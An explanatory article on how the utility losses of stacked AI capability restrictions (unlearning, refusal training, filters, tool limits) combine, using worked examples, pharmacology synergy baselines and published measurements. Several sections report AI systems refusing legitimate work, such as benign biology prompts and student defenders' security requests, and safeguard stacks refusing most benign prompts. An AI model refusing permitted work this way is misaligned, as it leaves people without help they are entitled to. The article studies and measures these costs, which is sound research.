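# The combined cost of AI capability restrictions that are each harmless alone

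## What a capability restriction is and how its cost is counted

A capability restriction is any deliberate change that stops an AI system from doing, knowing or reaching something. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, may, for example, leave texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, train the model to refuse requests for malware, filter its inputs and outputs, or withhold tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Most restrictions exist to prevent misuse or accidents, but most can also take away something an honest user wanted. Researchers usually measure this cost for one restriction at a time, and developers accept the restriction if the cost is small. But deployed systems have several restrictions at once, and the combined cost of this set, or stack, can be higher or lower than the separate tests suggest.

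The literature contains two expectations about combining restrictions that seem to conflict but could both be right. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that combining several safety techniques can bring "compounding performance degradation". Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that limiting a model's capability should be a separate goal from aligning it with human values. They expect that spreading the limits over several parts of a system will do less damage than applying them all to the model's weights. Neither paper tests its expectation with an experiment. Combined restrictions could do more damage than separate tests of each one suggest, but still less than a single restriction strong enough to do the whole job.

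### Where a restriction can act

Siddiqui and colleagues sort restrictions by whether they act on the training data, the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned), or the running system around the model.

At the data stage, a developer can filter a large collection of text, build a smaller one around the abilities it wants, or generate synthetic text. Filtering works only if the developer finds nearly every document that contributes to the unwanted ability. Mistakes are expensive to fix because the developer must retrain the model on a corrected collection. Even a thorough filter may fall short, since a model can sometimes infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones.

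Developers apply restrictions on the weights during or after training. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer displays the targeted knowledge. The simplest version that Barez and colleagues describe reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the unwanted text less predictable to the model. Used alone, this also damages unrelated knowledge, so developers often add a second term to the training objective that keeps the model close to its old behaviour on a retain set, which is data representing what the model should still know. Other methods push the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever it processes hazardous text.

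Restrictions on the running system do not change the model's weights. A system prompt gives the model rules to follow. Separate guard models classify prompts or answers and can block those they flag. Tool limits set which programs, files and accounts the model can reach, and some designs track where each piece of information came from so that text from an untrusted source cannot trigger a bank transfer. These controls can slow the system down, but task scores do not measure the slowdown.

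Who bears the cost also depends on whether a restriction suppresses an ability or removes it. Filters and refusals suppress an ability but leave the knowledge in the weights, so a developer can lift the restriction for a customer it trusts. Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove the ability for everyone, though unlearning often falls short, and researchers have brought back supposedly erased knowledge with a little further training. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) aims for suppression. It trains the model to refuse hazardous requests unless they follow a special marker, which the operator's software can insert but a user's message cannot.

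Some of this work has a more ambitious aim, which is a model with only the knowledge and abilities its job requires. A developer can pursue this with a blacklist, which removes specified dangerous abilities, or with a whitelist, which keeps the abilities the job needs and lets the rest fade. A whitelist is attractive because it guards against failures that nobody foresaw. It also changes which losses matter. If a model's only job is to sort insurance claims, its owner loses nothing when its knowledge of virology disappears, but the same change in a general assistant could matter a good deal.

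### Utility, loss and interaction

Any count of the cost therefore starts from a list of legitimate tasks, the things a system ought to do for the people it serves. Utility, written U(S), is the system's score on that list when the set of restrictions S is in force, and U(none) is its score without any. The individual loss of a restriction is the utility lost when that restriction applies alone. The combined loss of a whole stack is

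L(S) = U(none) − U(S).

For two restrictions A and B, the interaction is their combined loss minus the sum of their individual losses:

interaction = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B).

Suppose that a model solves 90 of 100 tasks when unrestricted, and that a developer then tries each restriction alone and both together.

| Restrictions in force | Tasks solved, U | Tasks lost, L |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 0 |
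| A | 88 | 2 |
| B | 87 | 3 |
| A and B | 80 | 10 |

The model with both restrictions solves 80 tasks, whereas adding the losses of 2 and 3 from the separate tests would predict 85. The interaction is 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 tasks. B reduces the number of tasks solved by 3 on an unrestricted model and by 8 on a model that already has A.

Losses are reinforcing when, as here, the combined loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses. If the model had solved 86 tasks under both restrictions, the combined loss would have been 4 and the interaction −1, so the losses would have been overlapping. An interaction of zero means the combined loss equals the sum of the individual losses.

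Since U is usually an average, a small loss in U can still be a large loss for one group of users. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports such a case for TrajSafe, a monitor that steers a model away from harm over the course of a conversation. Adding TrajSafe to Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old open-weight model, lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.4 points. The drops were concentrated in professional law and medicine. The monitor sometimes treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and pushed the model to recommend a specialist instead of answering.

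### What "harmless alone" can mean

Claims that a restriction is harmless can rest on different findings. The strictest is that the restriction alone causes no loss, or even raises the score. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) comes close to this. It found that safety measures during the first, largest phase of training did not meaningfully reduce general capability, and that early ones seemed mildly beneficial on average. But the finding depended on how the researchers ran the finished model. Under ordinary sampling, models with the early measures answered slightly more benign requests. Under SafeBeam, an algorithm that filters the model's output as it is produced, they refused modestly more benign requests, although the answers they did give were better. The study does not calculate an interaction, but a test under only one setting would miss this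 kind of shift.

More often, "harmless" means that the loss stays below an agreed tolerance. *SafeRI* (2026) tested a method that intervenes on single tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its answer, in models that process both images and text. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average score for general ability fell from 67.85 to 67.64, a loss of 0.21 points. The scores of three other small open-weight models changed by −1.47, +1.16 and −0.52 points. The method would pass on three of the four models with a tolerance of one point and on all four with a tolerance of two, so whether it counts as harmless depends partly on the tolerance chosen. A loss can also seem negligible because an alternative method causes a much larger one. DPO, a common way of training a model on preferred answers, reached almost the same safety score on Qwen3.5-9B but cut general ability to 44.95.

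The weakest sense is that the test found no loss because it could not have detected one, as when a developer uses 100 tasks to look for a drop of one or two. The next team tends to see all of these findings reported the same way, as "no significant impact on performance".

### How stacks come about

Often nobody designs a stack as a whole. A biosecurity team wants pathogen data out of the training set, while a security team adds a guard model for exploit code. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to demand deletion of their personal data, and Barez and colleagues point out that unlearning requests arrive one after another. A business that buys access may then add its own instructions and switch off tools it does not want staff to use. Each party has a reason to test the model with and without its own addition. These tests measure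 U(none), U(A) and U(B), but nobody is specifically responsible for measuring U(A and B).

In such studies, "unrestricted" usually means "without the restriction under study", so the baseline model may already have other restrictions. In the tests of *SafeRI*, the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B already scored 86.56 on the safety average, so it was hardly free of restrictions. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly complain that commercial developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same phase, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused a drop in performance. They conjecture that the restrictions are responsible.

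Two Anthropic models give an unusually direct view of a stack of restrictions in commercial use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This is a fallback, in which the user gets an answer from a weaker or more restricted model instead of a refusal. deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 also gives degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far ahead on tests of skills such as exploit development. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic lifted only some of the safeguards for Mythos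 5.

### When a lost ability counts as a loss

Fable 5's cyber restriction is meant to lower its score on exploit development. If L(S) included that drop, every restriction that worked would look harmful. L(S) should instead count the legitimate work that is lost along with the dangerous ability. People disagree about where legitimate work ends for dual-use knowledge, which serves both protection and attack.

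Barez and colleagues give the usual definition of unlearning, which is to forget the chosen material while keeping performance on *unrelated* tasks the same. Vaccine research is related to research on dangerous viruses, so a model could get worse at it and still meet this definition. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and benign science share vocabulary and reasoning pathways inside a model, and careless unlearning of hazardous science degrades the model's grasp of benign science. Unlearning can also weaken security, because a model that has forgotten how security holes work may fail to avoid them in the code it writes, as Barez and colleagues note.

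In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tried to specify which biology prompts a model should refuse, and for whom. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets. A model should refuse 249 of them, on matters such as evading the screening of DNA orders, for almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering, which a model should refuse to the public but may answer for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are benign, and a model should always answer them. An imaginary model that refuses all of the first two sets and answers all of the benign prompts would have a utility of 144 out of 144 for a member of the public. For a verified virologist, who also has a claim to answers on the dual-use set, the same model would have a utility of 144 out of 293, or 49%.

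Real models also make mistakes on the undisputed part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of the prompts that BioTIER says to withhold from the public, the best result among 52 models, but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Marshall and colleagues play this down somewhat because the wrongly refused prompts cluster close to the boundary with dangerous topics. That explains the errors, but the specialists labeled these prompts benign, so refusing them is still lost utility. The loss is also avoidable. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its refusal rate on the risky prompts from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on benign prompts moved by no more than about two points.

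Security work is harder to sort, since a defender's request can look exactly like an attacker's. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 real interactions from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate. The refusal rate was 12.2% overall, 34.3% for malware analysis, 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, and zero for reading logs. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, and the pattern held when students said they were defending.

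Under the working test in *Blind Refusal* (2026), knowledge is dual-use if someone could take the dangerous part of a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting. Much malware analysis would meet that test, yet the students were still entitled to the help. The test classifies knowledge, but the dispute is usually about the person asking. *CyberDualEval* (2026) separates security analysis, proof-of-concept code and working exploits, and scores how much of the remaining effort towards an attack an answer would save. This measures the danger more finely than a yes-or-no label, but someone still has to decide how much saved effort is too much.

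Better information about the user does not always help. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic closed the accounts in such cases because the researchers were doing sensitive work and trying to conceal it. It could not establish whether the purpose was benign, so it could not determine whether the unwritten proposal belongs in L(S).

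This disagreement can also affect the measured interaction. Suppose that the 5 extra tasks in the worked example, which the model fails only when A and B are both in force, are all requests to take apart malware. A developer who regards such requests as illegitimate removes them from the list. The unrestricted model then solves 85 of 95 tasks, against 83 under A, 82 under B and 80 under both. The combined loss is 5, which equals the sum of the separate losses of 2 and 3, so the test no longer shows an interaction. For the result to be meaningful to outsiders, the developer has to fix the task list before running the tests and report the disputed tasks separately.

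## How separate losses combine, and why no general bound exists

A system might solve 100 tasks without restrictions and 90 under either of two restrictions alone. How many it solves under both depends on which tasks each restriction blocks. If both block the same 10 tasks, it still solves 90. If they block entirely different tasks, the losses add and it solves 80. If the losses are independent, meaning that failing a task under one restriction doesn't change the chance of failing it under the other, the second restriction blocks a tenth of the 90 tasks the system can still solve under the first, which leaves 81.

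A measured score of 70 means the system fails 30 tasks with both restrictions in force, but it failed at most 20 different tasks across the separate tests. At least 10 tasks must therefore be solvable under either restriction alone but not under both. These losses are reinforcing, and more careful separate tests would not have revealed them, because the system passes those tasks in every separate test.

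The gap between 80 and 81 hardly matters, but it widens with more restrictions. The table shows how many of 100 tasks the model still solves when each restriction alone would leave it able to solve 90.

| Where the losses fall | Two restrictions | Five restrictions | Ten restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same tasks | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Independently | 81 | 59 | 35 |
| On different tasks | 80 | 50 | 0 |

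Failures are close to independent when a model has to follow many instructions at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.067 between failures on any two instructions, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The exceptions were mostly mechanical. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails every instruction that depends on the sentence count. The success rate on a single instruction can also fall as more are added, so multiplying rates from one-instruction tests may still overestimate how often a model follows all of them.

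In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) found that combined constraints can lower coding scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of an output format, a persona and a level of urgency. These are everyday prompt instructions, not safety restrictions, and the models are old. For each combination, the researchers added the three separate effects to the unconstrained score and compared this prediction with the actual score. GPT-4o-mini fell 12.2 points short of the prediction, or about 20 problems, when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, as an expert, under moderately urgent wording. Some constraints that were neutral or helpful alone were part of combinations with similarly large drops. The two GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect,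 and o3-mini did better with structured formats, so an interaction measured on one model may be absent in another.

### What counts as no interaction

The definition of interaction used so far takes addition as its baseline, so the score of 81 means the losses overlap slightly, with an interaction of −1. With independence as the baseline, 81 would mean no interaction, and 80 would mean the losses slightly reinforce each other. When the losses are larger, the two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. If two restrictions each leave a model able to do 60 of 100 tasks, addition predicts a combined score of 20 and independence predicts 36. A measured score of 30 would be 10 tasks above the addition prediction, which means the losses overlap, but 6 below the independence prediction, which means they reinforce each other.

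Pharmacologists have argued about this choice for much of the past century, because they need to know when two drugs do more together than expected. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, compare the two leading baselines. Bliss independence treats the drugs as separate chances of an effect. If they affect fractions y1 and y2 of the cells when given alone, the expected fraction for both is

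y = y1 + y2 − y1·y2.

*An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* also gives the equivalent form, in which the unaffected fractions multiply. Under Bliss, which assumes the drugs act independently, two drugs that each spare 90% of cells together spare 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

Loewe additivity, despite its name, is not the additive case. It adds doses instead of effects. Its starting point is a drug combined with itself, where two single doses should have the effect of one double dose. For doses x1 and x2 of different drugs, the expected effect y is the one that satisfies

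x1/D1(y) + x2/D2(y) = 1,

where D1(y) is the dose of the first drug that would produce y alone, and D2(y) is the same for the second.

This can change how we interpret the score of 70. Imagine an unlearning method that lowers a model's score by 10 tasks at normal strength and by 30 at double strength. If a developer uses it at normal strength on two different topics, and both rounds damage the model in the same way, Loewe's rule predicts a loss of 30. The score of 70 matches that prediction exactly, although it looked strongly reinforcing against the other two baselines. Tang and colleagues report that Loewe generally predicts a larger effect than Bliss when the response rises steeply with dose. The idea of a dose does not apply to every restriction, however, since a second identical filter would only block requests that the first already blocks.

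At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, scientists from both camps agreed that no baseline was best in all cases and that authors should state which one they used. Tang and colleagues think this agreement settled too little. They describe a tendency to choose the baseline with the lower expected effect because it makes synergy easier to find. A developer who wants to report that restrictions do not reinforce one another has the opposite incentive. The additive baseline suits that purpose better than the independent one because it predicts a larger loss, which the measured loss is less likely to exceed.

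According to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, the original papers meant Bliss for drugs with different targets and Loewe for drugs with the same target. By analogy, independence (Bliss) would suit an input filter combined with unlearning, and dose addition (Loewe) would suit two rounds of unlearning. Tang and colleagues are more doubtful about choosing a baseline by mechanism, because researchers often know too little about the mechanisms. They would call a pair non-interacting if its effect lies between the larger single effect and the lower of the two predictions. For AI systems, an easier remedy is to publish U(none), U(A), U(B) and U(A and B) so that readers can apply whichever baseline they prefer.

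### Two routes to the same task

Baselines are only predictions, and the true combined loss can be far greater than any of them. Suppose a system can answer a set of factual questions perfectly, either from memory or by searching the web. Restriction A makes the system unlearn the facts, and restriction B removes the search tool.

With either restriction alone, the system uses the route left open and answers everything, so each individual loss is zero. With both in force, it answers nothing. Any bound on the combined loss that uses only the two individual losses must therefore allow for a total loss even when both are zero, which means it excludes no possible outcome.

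Knowing that the individual losses are small but not zero does not help much either. In the earlier worked example, the system loses 2 tasks out of 100 under one restriction and 3 under the other. Those losses could come from just 3 tasks, if 2 need both memory and search and 1 needs only search. Any number of the other 97 could be completed with either memory or search, and would fail only when both are restricted. The combined loss could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 100 tasks, with the same separate test results in every case.

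The argument extends to any number of routes. If a task has n routes and each of n restrictions closes a different one, the system keeps its full score until the last route closes, so any n − 1 of the restrictions are harmless together. With ten restrictions, a developer could test all 45 pairs and find no loss. Of the 1,023 possible combinations, only the full set of ten, which the developer intends to ship, would fail.

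This elementary argument concerns what is possible, not what usually happens. Real routes are rarely perfect substitutes, so testing each restriction separately will often detect some loss. But partial substitutes are common in the work AI agents do. An agent that has forgotten how a software library works can read the documentation, and one that cannot open the documentation can run the code to see what it does.

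Pharmacology has a close analogue. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* describes two drugs that damage different sets of receptors on a cancer cell, which dies only if both sets are damaged. This is a clear case of biological synergy, but if the two drugs have the same dose-response curve, Loewe's rule can classify them as not interacting.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a mirror image of the two-route result. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone can reach it together if it needs one ingredient from each. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and sees the paper's value in applying it to AI agents that combine tools. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that required several earlier results at once.

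A task that needs both a search tool and a calculator fails as soon as the system loses either one. Removing the other adds no further loss, so the two losses overlap. Losses reinforce each other when a task can be done with either tool, because the system then fails only if it loses both. The same set of restrictions can therefore produce overlapping losses on one task list and reinforcing losses on another, depending on how many tasks need both tools and how many can be done with either.

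### A published theorem and some measurements

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) gives a formal version of the result that does not rely on alternative routes. It studies a model that serves different users from one set of weights. Each user has a profile, which turns down selected components inside the model to suppress a field such as biology. A user subject to two profiles gets the lower of the two settings at every component. Suppose a function f bounds the combined loss of two profiles in terms of their individual losses, across all models of this kind. The theorem states that f(0,0) must equal 1, where 1 is the loss of every task. Even if neither profile causes any loss alone, such a bound cannot rule out the loss of every task when the two are combined.

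The proof uses the fact that a test marks each answer right or wrong. The mark depends on the margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the alternatives. The model answers correctly as long as the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin is 1 on every question and each profile lowers it by 0.6. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so every answer is still correct, but both together lower it to −0.2, so every answer is wrong. The same happens whenever each profile removes more than half of the margin but less than all of it.

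In this example the damage inside the model adds up exactly, yet the test score goes from no loss to total loss. When two changes have additive effects on a model's internal workings, that is not evidence that their effects on its score will add. Vanagas and colleagues looked for such cases in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. When they combined a biology profile with a chemistry profile, the model wrongly answered 3 of the 92 related science questions it had answered correctly under each profile alone.

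The effect was much larger on SmolLM2-1.7B, another very small open-weight model. No single profile changed its score on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and US history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. The separate losses sum to at most 4.8 points, so the interaction accounts for at least 12.3. On Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, the three profiles lowered the score on related science subjects by 1.7, 2.3 and 0.6 points separately and by 4.1 points together, slightly less than the sum of 4.6. That gap is roughly one question, so the result is consistent with the losses simply adding up.

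A stack of restrictions can also exceed a tolerance when the losses don't reinforce each other. Vanagas and colleagues allowed a profile to raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by at most 10%. On Qwen3-1.7B the biology profile raised it by 9% and the chemistry profile by 10%, so both passed. Together they raised it by 18%, slightly less than the sum of the two increases but nearly double the limit.

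Both halves of the paper's subtitle, *Security Composes, Utility Does Not*, follow from the assumption that adding a restriction never raises a score. The score with two profiles is then no higher than the lower of their separate scores. For hazardous biology, this means that a score lowered by one profile stays at least that low when another is added. For legitimate tasks, it means only that the combined loss is at least as large as the larger individual loss. The assumption does not always hold. In 383 of 2,016 measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, turning down a single component raised a score, by as much as 4.3 points.

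### Filters that can only block

More useful bounds are available when the developer knows how the restrictions work. The simplest case is a set of filters that can only veto. Each one passes a request or blocks it, without changing the request or the answer. On a fixed set of requests, the stack blocks exactly those requests that at least one filter blocks. If the separate refusal rates are r1, r2, ..., rn, then

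largest single rate ≤ combined refusal rate ≤ r1 + r2 + ... + rn.

The lower bound holds because the stack blocks everything that its strictest filter blocks. The upper bound holds because every refusal comes from at least one filter, and the sum counts a request twice if two filters block it. Two filters that each refuse 10% of legitimate requests together refuse between 10% and 20%, so they could not produce the score of 70 discussed above. Alternative routes are not a problem here, because a request gets an answer only if every filter lets it through.

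Pairwise tests are informative in this case. Suppose three filters each refuse 10 of 100 requests, and each pair has 4 refusals in common. The separate refusals sum to 30, and subtracting the three overlaps of 4 leaves 18. This undercounts by one for each request that all three filters refuse, and there can be at most 4 of those, so the combined total is between 18 and 22. A developer can get the exact number by running each filter separately on the same requests and counting the requests that at least one filter refused.

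Both conditions, a pure veto and a fixed set of requests, can fail in practice. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of safeguards on benign prompts. When each safeguard ran alone, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83%, because two of the safeguards changed how the model generated its answer. The set of requests is also rarely fixed. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, and an agent may try something else, so the later filters receive requests that were never in the test.

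### When the sum is an upper bound

The upper bound for vetoes is an instance of a more general rule. Suppose that adding a restriction to a larger stack never costs more than adding it to a smaller stack contained in the larger one. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and economists know it as diminishing returns. In symbols, if every restriction in S is also in T, and A is in neither, then

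L(T and A) − L(T) ≤ L(S and A) − L(S).

The sum of the individual losses is then an upper bound on the combined loss. If the restrictions are added one at a time to an unrestricted system, the combined loss is the total of the increases in loss at each step. Each increase is no larger than the loss the same restriction would cause alone, because "alone" means adding it when no other restrictions are in place.

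Pure vetoes have this property, since a filter added to a larger stack has fewer unblocked requests left to block. So do tasks that need several abilities at once, because losing one ability is enough to make them fail. Tasks with alternative routes violate it as badly as possible. If a task can be done with either search or memory, removing search causes no loss on an unrestricted system but total loss on a system without memory. The worked example from the previous section also violates it, since restriction B made 3 tasks fail when applied alone and 8 when applied after A.

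A developer cannot confirm the condition by testing each restriction separately, because it compares the loss a restriction causes in small combinations with the loss it causes in large ones. Checking it therefore requires testing large combinations. The condition is most useful where there is an independent reason to believe it, as there is for vetoes.

### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent may send dozens of requests in the course of one task, and a refusal at any of them can end it. If a task has k steps, all of them necessary, and a restriction blocks each step independently with probability q, the agent completes the task with probability (1 − q)^k. The failure rate is

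1 − (1 − q)^k.

A filter that blocks 1% of steps stops 1% of one-step tasks, 9.6% of ten-step tasks, 39.5% of fifty-step tasks and 63.4% of hundred-step tasks. So a restriction can look harmless on a benchmark of single questions but make long tasks unreliable.

The measured interaction also depends on task length. Suppose two such filters each block 1% of steps, independently of each other. On one-step tasks, the loss is 1% for each filter alone and 1.99% for both together, which is almost exactly additive. On fifty-step tasks, the loss is 39.5% for each alone and 63.4% for both together. The individual losses sum to 79%, so the same filters now overlap by more than 15 points on the additive baseline. On the independent baseline, the interaction is zero in both cases.

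Real steps are seldom independent. If a filter reacts to a word that appears throughout a malware investigation, it may block every step of that task and no step of most others. The failure rate is then close to q, however long the task is. If we don't assume independence, the rate can be anywhere from q to kq, capped at 100%. The reasoning is the same as for vetoes, with steps in place of filters.

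If the agent can retry each blocked step once by a different method, and the filter independently blocks the retry with the same 1% probability, a step fails only once in 10,000 cases. A hundred-step task then fails about 1% of the time instead of 63.4%. But this requires a second method, which another restriction may remove.

### Small changes to the weights

For restrictions that change a model's weights, calculus gives an approximate rule. Let E(w) be the model's average prediction error on legitimate text when its weights are w, and suppose that the current weights are at a minimum of E. Moving the weights slightly in any direction then has no effect on E to a first approximation, because the slope is zero. What matters is the curvature, which a matrix H, called the Hessian, describes. A small change d raises the error by about

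½ d'Hd,

where d' is d written as a row so that the product is a single number. For two changes d1 and d2 made together, the increase is

½ (d1 + d2)'H(d1 + d2) = ½ d1'Hd1 + ½ d2'Hd2 + d1'Hd2.

The first two terms are the losses from each change alone, and the cross term d1'Hd2 is their interaction. It is positive when the two changes damage the model in the same way, negative when one partly undoes the other, and zero when they do not interfere.

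If a developer makes n equal changes of size d in the same direction, the total change is nd and the increase in error is n² times that of a single change. If the changes do not interfere, the increase is only n times as large. Ten changes that each raise the error by 0.1% would therefore raise it by 10% if they share a direction and by 1% if they do not interfere. In both cases, each change would look equally harmless when tested alone.

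In this approximation, two changes with individual losses c1 and c2 have a combined loss of at most (√c1 + √c2)², because the curvature at a minimum is never negative. Two changes with a loss of one unit each therefore have a combined loss of at most four, and if both losses are exactly zero, the combined loss is zero too. The bound doesn't apply to the two-route example because unlearning a whole body of facts and removing a tool are not small changes near a minimum.

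The bound has other limits in practice. It applies to a smooth measure of error, but a benchmark counts right and wrong answers, so its score can drop suddenly when margins cross zero. A model trained for general use is also unlikely to be exactly at the minimum for one developer's list of legitimate tasks. The slope then adds a term to the loss from each change. These terms don't affect the cross term, but they can cancel a large curvature term and make the loss from a single change look like zero, in which case the bound no longer holds. The approximation also gets worse as the changes grow. In a related test on Qwen3-1.7B, Vanagas and colleagues used the slope alone to estimate the effect of turning down single components. The estimates had the right sign in 92% of cases but increasingly understated the damage from larger changes.

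Two changes can affect different weights and still have a large cross term, because every input passes through the whole network. The method in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) restricts each new unlearning step so that, to a first approximation, it does not disturb earlier deletions, but this does not guarantee that the model stays useful. The formula also takes d2 as given, whereas an unlearning method computes its second change on a model that the first has already altered. Writing utility as U(S), a function of the set alone, is therefore a simplification, because it ignores the order of the changes. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) found that this order can strongly affect the result.

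### Why privacy losses have a general bound

Separate losses do combine predictably in differential privacy, which limits how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person in a database. In its basic form, a computation has a privacy loss of at most e if adding, removing or changing one person's record never makes any output more than exp(e) times as likely. When someone runs k such computations on the same database, these factors multiply to exp(e)^k = exp(ke), so the total privacy loss is at most ke.

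This works because the definition is worst-case. The limit on each step holds for every database and every output, whatever the earlier steps have revealed. The utility loss from a single restriction, by contrast, is only an average over one list of tasks, measured on a system with no other restrictions, so it does not show what that restriction will do once others are in place.

One could similarly define a restriction's worst-case loss as the most utility that can be lost by adding it to any stack. These losses sum to an upper bound on the combined loss, because restrictions can be added one at a time and each removes at most its worst-case loss. In the two-route example, however, each restriction has a worst-case loss of 100 tasks, so the bound is 200 lost tasks out of 100, which is true but useless. Measuring worst-case losses also takes many tests, since with ten restrictions, each one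 has to be tested on 512 possible stacks of the others.

The bound in differential privacy also concerns only privacy. A program that ignores the database and prints random numbers has no privacy loss however often it runs, but it is useless. Practical methods usually obtain their guarantee by adding noise, and the privacy bound does not limit how much the noise reduces accuracy. Vanagas and colleagues name a worst-case guarantee in the style of differential privacy as an open problem for their profiles, but they want it to guarantee that suppressed knowledge stays out of reach, which would not ensure that legitimate abilities survive.

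## Removing knowledge from one model again and again

People ask developers to delete their data at different times, so each deletion starts from a model that earlier deletions have already changed. Many restrictions of the same kind therefore accumulate in the same weights. Under the second-order argument in the previous section, the total damage could grow in proportion to the number of requests or much faster. Experiments with repeated unlearning show how fast it grows with real methods, although nearly all of them use small or old open-weight models.

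### How the methods work

Gradient ascent, the reversed training described earlier, makes the unwanted text less probable with every step. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, prove for a simple logistic classifier that the gradient never shrinks below a fixed positive size, so the weights keep moving for as long as the training runs. Developers therefore usually add a term for the retain set and minimise

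total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss,

where λ sets the weight given to preserving other knowledge.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push weaker as the forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. The forget loss is the average of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. Compared with gradient ascent, each step then pushes against the answer with a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the weight. With β at 0.5, the weight is down to 0.18 by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, cite a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. A variant called SimNPO needs no reference copy. It works with the log-probability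 of the unwanted answer divided by the answer's length.

Developers can also train the model to answer "I don't know" (IDK). They pair each question about the unwanted material with a refusal and train the model to prefer the refusal. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression. The risk is that the model also refuses questions nobody wanted to block.

Task-vector subtraction begins, oddly, by teaching a copy of the model the unwanted text even better. The difference between the copy's weights and the original weights w is the task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple s of it:

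new weights = w − s × (copy's weights − w).

The copy can improve only until it predicts the text perfectly. Wuerkaixi and colleagues argue that this limit makes the method less likely than gradient ascent to overshoot.

### Five requests in a row

As an illustration, Ren and colleagues calculate in their survey that if each request takes away 3% of the remaining utility, 20 requests take away about 45%. This is the independence baseline again; adding the losses would give 60%. They warn that the loss per request is often much greater than 3%. A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the same percentage loss for every request.

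Belieni and colleagues removed knowledge of ten fictitious authors from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, in five requests of two authors each, and measured utility after each request. The ten came from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors whom a model can know only from extra training. Utility was a harmonic mean of scores on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts, and was 0.599 before the first request. All four removal methods included a retain term.

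| Method | Utility after one request | Utility after five | Five times the first loss | Actual loss after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | 0.562 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.562 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.159 | 0.375 | 0.440 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.496 | 0.075 | 0.103 |
| SimNPO | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.310 | 0.136 |

With three of the methods, the total loss after five requests was more than five times the loss from the first, so the losses seem to reinforce each other. With SimNPO, nearly half of the total loss came with the first request. Compounding the first loss as a percentage, as Ren and colleagues do, doesn't change the conclusion for any of the four methods.

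The comparison assumes that each later request, applied alone to the original model, would have caused the same drop in performance as the first, which the researchers did not test. The assumption is reasonable because each request contains 40 questions of the same kind, but some authors may be harder to remove than others. The pattern also holds on a 3B model from the same family, where NPO lowered performance by 0.009 after the first request and by 0.211 after all five, about 23 times as much.

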